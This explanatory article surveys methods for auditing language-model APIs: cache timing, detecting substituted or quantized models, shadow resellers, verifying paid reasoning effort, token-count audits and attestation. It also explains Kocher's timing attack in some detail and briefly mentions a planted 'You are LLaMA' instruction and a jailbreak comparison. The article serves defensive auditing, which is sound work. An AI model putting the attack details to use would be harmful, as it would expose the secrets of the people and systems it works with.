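In total, "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as if the large model had worked alone. With more possible tokens, each one is proposed and accepted with probability min(p, q) and chosen as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), which add up to p. A poor small model wastes time but can't change the distribution. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof to whole sequences. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, who developed the method independently, note in *Accelerating Large Language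 Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) that the distribution is preserved only up to the hardware's rounding errors.

The method saves time by doing more arithmetic. If the service accepts 80% of drafted tokens and the small model drafts five at a time, each run of the large model yields 3.69 tokens on average, but the arithmetic per token rises by a factor of 1.63. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found that acceptance falls for later tokens in a draft, which makes long drafts less useful than a constant acceptance rate would suggest. In Leviathan and colleagues' tests on translation and summarisation, the best small model made an 11-billion-parameter model 2.3 to 3.4 times faster.

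Some services may use a version that changes the outputs. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), a common shortcut is to pick the replacement from the large model's full distribution. In the example, this would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. An observer who knew the correct probability could detect the shortcut by repeating the query a few hundred times.

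Even the exact version affects timing, because it produces easily predicted text faster. Gu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues, that used the delays between data packets to infer a model's replies.

### Timing attacks and how to stop them

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that response times could reveal a complete secret key. These systems raise a number y, which an eavesdropper can often see, to a secret power x and keep the remainder after dividing by a public number. A simple program for this goes through the binary digits of x, squaring at each one and doing an extra multiplication only if the digit is 1.

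An attacker who knows the first few digits can calculate, for each y, how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1. If the total time tends to be longer when this multiplication is slow, the digit is probably 1. The attacker then uses the same measurements to guess the following digit. After a wrong guess, later predictions stop matching the times, so the attacker can correct it. In Kocher's experiment, which handled digits in pairs, 250 measurements favoured a correct guess over an incorrect one 88.5% of the time.

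Later attacks used timing to extract encryption keys, private web information and data from other programs on the same computer. Kocher co-discovered one of these attacks, Spectre. It exploits speculative execution, a technique in which a processor does work in advance that may turn out to be unnecessary. The same technique inspired speculative decoding.

The obvious defence is *constant-time* code, which takes the same time whatever the secret is. Kocher warned that such code is hard to write, because compilers and memory caches can introduce new variations. It also tends to be slow, since every operation must take as long as the slowest one. A program can instead hold each result until a fixed time, but its power consumption may still reveal when the computation finished.

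Random delays are less effective because an attacker can average them out, although the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 measurements when the times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises this to (1,000/10)² × 1,000, or 10 million, but makes every operation several seconds slower. Kocher preferred to disguise y with a secret random factor before the calculation and remove its effect afterwards, which takes only a few extra multiplications.

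A language model company can hide its cache by delaying hits so that they take as long as misses. Gu and colleagues point out that customers would lose the faster replies, but the company would still save processing time. For the embedding model, the company would hold a result that was ready after 0.035 seconds until about 0.09 seconds.

Response times are weak evidence against a company that wants to hide something, because the company can delay its replies. Gu and colleagues' audit worked because the companies they caught were not disguising their response times. A reply that arrives faster than the hardware could process the whole prompt still shows that the company did some of the work earlier or skipped it. But a slow reply might come from full processing, a busy server or a deliberate wait, so customers can't rely on it to tell whether they got all the computation they paid for.

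Token counts have a similar weakness, since the company being audited supplies them. OpenAI says that qualifying for the cached price doesn't guarantee that a request reused stored keys and values or ran faster. The count therefore shows how OpenAI billed the request, which may differ from what its computers did.

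## Cheaper models served under another model's name

Prompt caching and speculative decoding let a company do less work for almost exactly the same reply. A company can save more by running a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for while charging for the advertised one. The replies then differ, but sometimes too little for the customer to notice.

The substitute might be a smaller model, an older one or a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so a quantized copy can run on fewer chips. Rounding the parameters causes slight changes in the probability of each possible next token. A 4-bit copy usually differs more from the original than an 8-bit copy, because 4 bits allow only 16 values and 8 bits allow 256.

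Saving money is not the only motive. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider may also reroute requests when the right version is busy. They tried several simple checks that need only the text of the replies, and none of them reliably exposed a quantized copy:

- **Asking the model what it is.** Models usually gave their family and developer, but questions about size or precision got a right answer less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually got other models to give the wrong name.
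- **Comparing test scores.** An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 78.2% for the original. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%.
- **Training a classifier.** Classifiers can tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than a coin toss at separating originals from 8-bit copies.
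- **Turning off randomness.** A model that always picks the likeliest token should give the same reply everywhere. In practice, none of the services' replies to 100 prompts exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy, probably because chips and software round numbers differently.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The auditor collects one set from the service and the other from a trusted copy of the advertised model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the auditor can run the trusted copy on their own hardware.

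Cai and colleagues used a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which they calculated by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. Let A be the average count for pairs of replies from the service, B the average for pairs from the trusted copy, and C the average for pairs with one reply from each. The measure is A + B − 2C, which is zero if the service and the trusted copy have the same distribution of replies.

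Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the trusted copy returns "yes" 70% of the time while the service returns it 60% of the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the service match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.54. The measure is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02.

The measure is rarely exactly zero, even when both sets of replies come from the same model. The auditor therefore shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the measure each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the auditor reports a difference.

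This version of the measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it would not distinguish two models that use the same tokens equally often at each position but combine them differently. Similarly, correlations between pairs of spins can miss a difference that involves four spins.

A provider can weaken the test by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If a fifth of the replies come from the substitute, every difference in token frequency shrinks to a fifth, and the test's measure, which is the sum of the squared differences, shrinks to a twenty-fifth. The general ceiling on what N queries can show shrinks to a fifth. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test's power fell to about 0.05, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the power was below 0.2 even when every reply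 came from the 8-bit copy.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or it can disclose less. Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability, which is much more sensitive to a change of model than the text is, but a provider can stop supplying these numbers. Several major providers removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. A provider can also keep secret the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. A disappointing test score might then come from a high temperature instead of a worse model.

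### A rank test and the 8-bit copies

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses ordinary prompts, so a provider can't easily recognise an audit. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores every reply based on how high its tokens appear in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then finds where the service's reply ranks among the other 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.

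If the service runs the right model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute model's ranks tend to cluster, and a standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the test's power for every share of substituted replies from none to all, and took the average.

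| Model | Average power, 4-bit copy | Average power, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

A test that flagged 5% of cases at random would score 0.05, so the last two results are no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues' two other methods also failed on the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, with average power of at most 0.09.

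Quantization can be easier to detect in a very small model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines a 4-bit copy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. If a share ε of replies comes from the copy, and each of those is detected with probability q, the chance of detecting none of them in m requests is about e^(−εqm). To reduce this chance to δ, an auditor needs ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests, which is about 80 when ε = 0.1, q = 0.37 and δ = 0.05. One apparently useful signal reflected only the length of the replies.

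Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services. Their test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two providers in more than 96% of trials. This shows that the replies differed from those of the trusted copy, but it doesn't show why. At a third service, the discrepancy measure flagged Mistral 7B every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, and the rate fell to 21% when the researchers restored it.

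### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, and many don't document their choices. They use different temperatures, and some exclude the least likely tokens or penalize tokens the model has already used. Some add a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the customer's message. Any of these choices can make an honest provider appear to have substituted another model when a test compares its service with one standard version.

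Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore count a provider as honest if its replies could have come from the advertised model under at least one of a range of legitimate configurations. Their test is for services that send only some requests to a substitute model. They reasoned that an honest choice of settings makes all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute adds a few replies that stay surprising whatever the settings.

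The *surprisal* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Using natural logarithms, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model over a reply and, at each position t, calculates the surprisal sₜ of the actual token, along with the average surprisal Hₜ and variance σₜ² that the model's own choices would have there. The reply's score at temperature T is

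z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

with every quantity calculated at that temperature. For example, if the tokens' surprisals add up to 150, the expected total is 120 and the standard deviation is 10, the score is 3. Subtracting the expected surprisal matters because an unusual word is less informative in a poem, where many words could come next, than in the middle of a stock phrase.

The audit then has four steps:

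1. Send N ordinary prompts, and get one reply to each.
2. Calculate every reply's score at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and choose the temperature at which the scores add up to as near zero as possible.
3. Count the replies that score above 3 at that temperature.
4. Flag the service if the count is above a threshold.

Step 2, the *temperature alignment*, removes most of the shift that affects all the replies. Replies generated at a high temperature look surprising when scored at a low one, but their scores centre on zero once the auditor matches the temperature. Without this step, the threshold has to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the test's power fell to zero in three of the four main comparisons.

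Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate a temperature, gives more weight to replies with a larger variance, such as long ones. Mei and colleagues give every reply equal weight. The two methods yield almost the same temperature, but equal weighting leaves fewer high scores among honest replies produced with penalties or a system prompt. In one comparison, equal weighting lowered the threshold from 10 replies in 200 to 5 and raised the power from 0.06 to 0.69.

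To set the threshold, the auditor generates replies from the advertised model under 16 to 19 configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits with each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of these audits do not exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold, so the false-alarm rate should be at most about 5% under every configuration in the set.

The thresholds for 200 replies were between 5 and 8. If a substitute answers a tenth of requests, it produces about 20 of the 200 replies. The audit then succeeds only if roughly 6 to 9 of those 20 score above 3, or slightly fewer if some honest replies also do by chance.

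### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues audited two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many providers offer through OpenRouter. Some of their requests set the temperature to 0.5 and limited replies to 30 tokens. The rest imitated an ordinary user's requests, with the provider's default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 for each of the 26 services classed as honest and ordinary. Keeping it that low required including penalties among the legitimate configurations. Without them, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies.

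The classification relied on what providers disclosed and a brief check that they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 had secretly used a close substitute that the test missed, Mei and colleagues would have counted the miss as a correct result.

To measure statistical power, the researchers mixed real replies from substitute models with replies from their own copy of the advertised model. The table shows the results when a tenth of 200 requests went to the substitute.

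| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, ordinary user settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
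| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Adapted versions of the discrepancy and rank tests, with thresholds that allowed for the same range of honest configurations, had no power in the two main comparisons with short replies.

The three weaker results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power to 0.62 and 0.71 for short replies. But for replies from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, the power never exceeded 0.07, even when a quarter of the 400 requests went to the substitute. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so how a company runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it chooses. More requests help only if the substitute's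 replies score above 3 often enough to raise the count above the threshold.

API-TAIL also counts 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model as legitimate, so it isn't meant to catch quantization. Three Qwen services openly used 4-bit parameters, and it flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. Another service openly added its own system prompt but was apparently running the right model. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with ordinary ones.

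The study's authors work for TokenRhythm Technologies, a Chinese AI infrastructure company. They include its chief executive, Yunhe Wang, and its chief technology officer, Kai Han, whose roles 新浪财经's *王云鹤创业估值数亿美元，押注多模型Harness和Agent* (2026) describes. 金融界's *基元律动完成数千万美元融资 推中国版OpenRouter平台公测* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company opened a public trial of its platform for selling access to many models. It therefore has a commercial interest in a test that clears honest resellers and exposes dishonest ones. Mei and colleagues say they fixed the configurations and thresholds before scoring any of the services' replies. Repeating an audit costs at most 16 cents in fees and takes about eight minutes on a graphics chip.

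Neither this test nor the rank test works for closed models such as GPT-5, because both require the model's parameters. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a trusted service to compare with, such as the developer's own. It repeatedly asks both services to make a simple choice, such as picking a number, because models differ in how often they give each answer. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models in which the substitute answered every request. But a change of settings can also trigger it, and a relay that recognised the questions could send them to the right model.

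### How common are false claims?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied *shadow APIs*, their term for resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them, without disclosing where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used a *fingerprinting* method that sends a set of prompts and finds which known model gives the most similar replies. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 45.83%, the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the replies were unusually far from the official ones. In a trial on services the researchers set up themselves, the method was right 96% of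 the time.

The three resellers are not a random sample, so these figures don't show how common substitution is across all services. Not all of the 11 mismatches would save money, either. One service's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o. Others look like cheap substitutes, such as a GPT-4o-mini that matched the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

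The fingerprints of two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion parameters. Yet the services' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5, a surprisingly small drop for such a weak model. The fingerprint may have identified the wrong substitute, or the services may have used GLM-4-9B for only some requests. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

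A service can pass a model-matching test and still give less accurate answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three services matched the advertised model, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% from Google directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model with less hidden reasoning. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a connection.

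### Does an undetected substitute harm the customer?

These researchers disagree about whether a provider is being honest when it serves an 8-bit copy of a model without disclosing it. Cai and colleagues treat this as a substitution, while Mei and colleagues treat it as one of many legitimate ways to run the model.

The argument for tolerating such copies is that customers pay for replies. If a cheaper model gave the same distribution of replies to every prompt as the advertised model, customers would get replies just as good. They already accept speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts much of the text. Many of the 8-bit copies that Cai and colleagues tested scored within the original's normal variation between runs.

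One objection, made by Cai and colleagues, is that an undisclosed substitution breaks an implicit contract, even if the provider meant no harm. On this view, customers lose money when they pay full price for a cheaper product, whether or not they can tell the difference. Disclosure would answer this objection, and many services in Mei and colleagues' study advertise 8-bit or 4-bit parameters.

Researchers have a further reason to care, because they publish results under a model's name. Zhang and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash by disguising their requests. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, the official service scored 0.90 and the three resellers about 0.67. A safety study that relied on a reseller would have understated the risk of the official model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers would have a direct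 cost of $115,000 to $140,000, though they chose the 30% only as an illustration.

When a substitution goes undetected, it has usually been tested only on some inputs, and the models may differ more on others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, close to the 44.6% of GPT-4o-mini, the model it seems to have replaced, but on AIME 2025 it scored 3.3% to GPT-4o-mini's 14.4%. A customer who checked the service with GPQA alone might have accepted the substitute and then relied on it for harder mathematics. Quantization can also change how safe or biased a model is in ways that ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't detect.

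Customers who want the advertised parameters, not just similar replies, need *attestation*, a signed statement from protected hardware about which program it ran. Cai and colleagues found that the protection reduced tokens per second on a model with 8 billion parameters by about 15% for a single request, but by less than 3% when the service handled 64 requests at once. Customers would then have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider would have to agree to use the hardware.

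## Paying for hidden reasoning in language models

Many language models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Commercial services usually hide most of this text from customers but charge for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can't see reasoning tokens but pay for them as output tokens. In an example from an answer on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.

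Some services show a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic warns in *extended thinking* that customers pay for the full reasoning, not the summary, so the number on the bill won't match the text they receive. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for hiding the full text: competitors could train similar models on it, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might reveal private information.

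Customers can often choose an *effort* setting, which controls how many tokens the model spends. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* lists five levels. Claude skips thinking for simple tasks at the lowest level and always thinks, with no limit on depth, at the highest. The price per token is the same at every level, but higher levels usually cost more because they use more tokens. However, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, whose example uses a newer model, Claude decides for each request whether to think, and no level guarantees that it will. So a small token count on one high-effort request is not evidence of cheating.

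The customer receives an answer and the number of reasoning tokens the service reports. The same answer could follow 500 tokens of reasoning or 5,000, and the customer can't count them. The service might have used a different effort level from the one the customer chose, or it might have reported the wrong number of tokens, and these problems need different tests.

### Two requests and a coin toss

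*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) introduced SWAP, a test of whether a relay leaves the effort setting unchanged when it forwards a request to the company that runs the model. A relay that charges a flat monthly fee saves money by lowering the effort, while one that resells tokens at a markup earns more by raising it. When the researchers changed the setting in requests to models from four major providers, all four processed them without any error or sign of the change.

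A relay can also rewrite the token counts and delay its replies, so SWAP ignores both and uses only the answers:

1. The auditor creates a new problem that a program can mark.
2. The auditor sends it to the relay twice, once at the paid effort and once at a lower "control" effort, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first.
3. The program marks both answers. The paid request wins, loses or ties.
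4. The auditor repeats this with new problems until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.

One kind of problem uses the game of Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of stones from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Given heaps of 8, 21, 33 and 61 stones, for example, the model must find a winning first move, such as taking one stone from the heap of 21. A program can check the move with simple binary arithmetic. The heap sizes change every time, so the relay can't store the answers in advance.

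Suppose the relay quietly replaces the paid effort with the control effort. The two answers are then two draws from the same distribution, so if one is better, it is equally likely to come from either request. The chance that the paid request wins seven times in a row, leaving out ties, is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. If the relay applies the paid setting and the problems are well chosen, the paid request should win much more often than it loses.

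An auditor using SWAP presumes that the relay is cheating and certifies it only if it gives better answers to the paid requests, whereas most audits presume that a service is honest and look for evidence against it. Unlike tests for model substitution, SWAP doesn't require a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

### Keeping score by betting

An auditor who waited for seven wins in a row would eventually certify every relay, because even a fair coin will land heads seven times in a row if tossed for long enough.

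SWAP avoids this by using a gambler's money as the score. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each pair of requests, bets a fixed fraction f of the current total on the paid answer. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If wins and losses are equally likely, the gambler neither gains nor loses money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the score after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of falsely certifying a relay that treats both requests alike.

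The best fraction to bet depends on how often the paid answer wins, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. SWAP spreads the starting money evenly over every fraction from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. After s wins and l losses, the score is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ˡ df

With no losses, this equals (2ˢ⁺¹ − 1)/(s + 1). Six straight wins give 127/7, or about 18.1, which is not quite enough. Seven give 255/8, or about 31.9, and the audit stops. If the paid request loses once before reaching the threshold, it needs ten wins. (Zhang and colleagues also list one model as certified after six pairs, which this formula doesn't allow.)

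If a share ρ of pairs are not ties, and the paid answer wins a share θ of those, the expected number of pairs is roughly

ln 20 / (ρ × [θ ln 2θ + (1 − θ) ln 2(1 − θ)])

With no ties, an honest service should need about 8 pairs if the paid answer wins 90% of the time, 36 if it wins 70% and 149 if it wins 60%. Halving the lead over 50% makes the audit about four times as long. SWAP stops without a certificate after three times the number of pairs an honest service should need, or after 20 pairs if that is more.

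### What the audits found

Zhang and colleagues tried to find suitable problems for 27 models from 11 providers and succeeded for 20. They then built their own relay so that they would know the right verdict. SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones, within the 5% limit. It certified none of the services that lowered the effort and then delayed the reply to hide the change. For Gemini 3 Flash, these delayed replies took 31.6 seconds, compared with 34.1 for honest ones and 7.6 for downgraded ones without a delay, so a customer would have had trouble detecting the change by timing replies. A certificate cost between $0.001 and $3.70 in fees, and no more than $0.20 for 13 of the models.

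They also audited seven commercial relays, labelled A to G. Relay A passed all 20 of its audits, and each of the others failed at least one. In total, 69 of the 89 audits ended in a certificate. The results for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, show how different the failures can be.

| Relay | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | Certified |
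| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | Certified |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | Not certified, apparent downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | Not certified, apparent upgrade |

Relay C's answers were poor at both settings, as if neither request had received much reasoning. Relay G's were good at both, as if it had run the low-effort request at a higher effort. When a relay does this, customers who pay by the token pay for reasoning they tried to avoid. One relay that seemed to do this charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as a relay that applied the setting.

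SWAP labels a failure as a downgrade or an upgrade by comparing the average of its two scores with the midpoint of the scores on an honest service. By this measure, 9 of the 20 failures were downgrades and 11 were upgrades. Some of these labels depend on very small differences in score. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the honest scores were 0.95 and 0.67. Relays F and B both scored close to this, but SWAP labels relay F (0.90 and 0.70) a downgrade and relay B (0.90 and 0.72) an upgrade.

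A failed audit is weaker evidence than a certificate, because the 5% limit applies only to false certificates and the proof doesn't limit how often an honest relay fails. The models also changed during the study. On an honest service, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash's scores at the two efforts ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 over four dates, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 26 pairs on one date and 104 on another. SWAP sends both requests at about the same time, so such changes don't make a certificate less reliable, but they can make one harder to get. Relays with large discrepancies, such as C and G in the table, are much harder to excuse than those that narrowly failed.

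### When extra effort makes no difference

SWAP needs problems on which more reasoning gives better answers. If a problem is so easy that the model always solves it, or so hard that it never does, every pair is a tie and the score stays at 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the difficulty at which the model starts to fail at low effort but still succeeds at the paid effort. For Claude Opus 5.5, the task they used was adding up the digits of a long number. At low effort, the model reasoned more as the numbers got longer, then suddenly reasoned much less and usually answered wrongly, while at high effort it was almost always right.

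They found no such point for six models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Step 5 Preview, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and both the standard and Flash versions of GLM 5.3. These models still reason at length about hard problems at low effort, so the two effort levels tend to succeed or fail together. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two levels gave the same result in 29 of 30 pairs.

Claude Fable 5.2, the seventh, used 15,680 tokens at low effort to add up the digits of a 3,840-digit number correctly. The researchers saw a difference between low and high effort only once, when they asked how many arrangements of nine letters satisfied more than ten conditions. The model got this wrong at low effort after about 11,000 tokens and right at high effort after about 22,000. At about $1.30 a pair, the researchers expected a full audit to cost more than $10 and decided that ordinary users wouldn't pay for it.

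Zhang and colleagues argue that customers lose little from a downgrade, since the answers are about as good. This holds for the problems they tried, all of which a program can mark. They suggest that the difference might be larger in writing or analysis, where nobody has a consistent way to score the answers. Customers could lose money even if the answers are equally good, because a relay might charge them for 22,000 tokens of reasoning but buy only 11,000. The closer the two effort levels come to input-output equivalence, the less an audit of answers can reveal about which one the relay used.

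### Downgrades to a middle level

A certificate shows that the paid requests received better treatment than the control requests. Zhang and colleagues write that it means the relay faithfully carried out the paid effort, but a relay that lowered the paid effort to a middle level could also receive a certificate.

Suppose an honest relay's paid answers would beat low-effort answers 90% of the time, with no ties. The expected number of pairs is about 8, so the auditor allows 25. If the relay runs the paid requests at a middle effort level and still wins 80% of the time, it needs only about 16 pairs and will probably get the certificate. If the downgrade reduces its share of wins to 70%, it needs about 36 and will probably fail. Whether the audit catches the relay depends on how much better the middle level is than the lowest. The 5% limit doesn't cover this case because the paid answers still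 win more than half the time, and the 3.7% figure doesn't cover it because the researchers' own relay lowered the effort all the way to the control level.

An auditor can make the test stricter by using the next level down as the control. If the relay turns "max" into "high", for example, the results for "max" and "high" requests will differ only by chance. But the gap between neighbouring levels is usually smaller, so the audit takes longer, and for some models it may be impossible. This comparison also wouldn't expose a relay that lowered every request by one level, because the paid request would still get more reasoning than the control.

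The researchers suspect that in one commercial audit, relay B raised low effort to a level between low and the paid effort, though the model itself might have changed. On the relay, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.92 at low effort and 0.93 at the paid effort, compared with 0.78 at low effort on the honest service. Its low-effort replies took 12.9 seconds on the relay, compared with 8.9 on the honest service and 39.1 at the paid effort. The relay was not ignoring the setting altogether, because at the lowest setting, "minimal", the model got every answer wrong, as it did on the honest service. The betting score never rose above 3.3.

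SWAP also assumes that the relay can't recognise the auditor's problems and give full effort only to those.

### Estimating the length of the reasoning

SWAP doesn't check the token count on the bill. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to check it in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* with PALACE, a method that estimates how many hidden reasoning tokens an answer should have needed. In one reply they reproduce, hidden reasoning made up 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens, so an error in the hidden count would affect most of the bill.

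PALACE uses a small language model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens. The provider first releases a set of prompts, reasoning texts and answers, so the auditor can count the reasoning tokens in each example. The estimator takes a prompt and an answer, assesses how hard the problem is, and estimates the count. During training, it gets a reward of 1 minus its relative error, or zero if the error is above 100%. If the true count is 3,000, an estimate of 2,400 gets a reward of 0.8. PALACE has separate versions of the estimator for mathematics, coding, medicine and general questions, and a simple classifier selects the version for each prompt. When a customer submits a real prompt and answer, PALACE compares its estimate with the count on the bill and flags a large difference.

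Wang and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it was within 33% of the true count. Their 1.5-billion-parameter estimator was correct for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 58% of coding problems and 60% of medical questions. This is better than guessing from the lengths of the prompt and answer alone, but too rough to judge a single bill, because about four in ten accurately reported counts for medical questions would differ from the estimate by more than a third.

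A modest overcharge could also go undetected if it is within the tolerance. Wang and colleagues mention a test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would cost the customer more than $12,000. Even if the estimate was exactly right, a 30% overstatement would fall inside the 33% margin. Adding up many requests makes the estimate more accurate if the errors cancel out, but not if the estimator is consistently too high or too low.

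PALACE also can't measure the length of the reasoning on a particular request. The same prompt can lead to the same answer through reasoning of very different lengths, and the estimator can only learn the typical length in the data the provider released.

### Audits that trust the provider's evidence

Hoque and colleagues tested PALACE and two other auditing schemes against a provider that deliberately overstates its token counts. The second scheme checks whether the hidden reasoning appears relevant to the answer. The third, designed for services that show the reasoning, checks whether the reported counts are consistent over many requests. All three accepted inflated counts, which in some tests were many times the true number.

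Each scheme checks a proxy that usually accompanies an honest count but doesn't prove that the model generated those tokens. The provider also controls much of the evidence for the proxy. Hoque and colleagues found that improvements to the schemes made cheating harder but still couldn't prove that a count was honest. They attacked the auditing schemes themselves, not commercial services, so their results show what a dishonest provider could do but not how often providers do it.

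The lesson applies beyond these three schemes, because hidden reasoning leaves so little for an outsider to check. Even a more accurate estimator would only estimate the count. To verify it, an auditor needs evidence about the computation, and the provider must not be able to choose that evidence freely.

### Attestation, proofs and running it again

The first option is attestation by protected hardware. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash together with a fresh number from the customer, so that the provider can't reuse an old signature.

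A token counter protected inside an enclave can certify how many tokens it received. This is enough when the customer can see the text and only the count is in doubt. Hoque and colleagues point out that when the reasoning is hidden, the counter doesn't prove that the model generated the tokens while answering the request. The evidence has to cover the model's own computation. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) put the slowdown from running a model on a protected graphics chip at about 20%. They add that only certain Nvidia hardware supports this, so companies that use other chips would have to rebuild their systems.

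The second option is a cryptographic proof, a piece of data the customer can use to verify that a particular computation produced a particular result. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation and doesn't reveal the model's parameters, but producing it takes far more work than running the model. Existing proof systems also require whole-number arithmetic, whereas language models normally use decimals, which chips round slightly differently from one run to the next.

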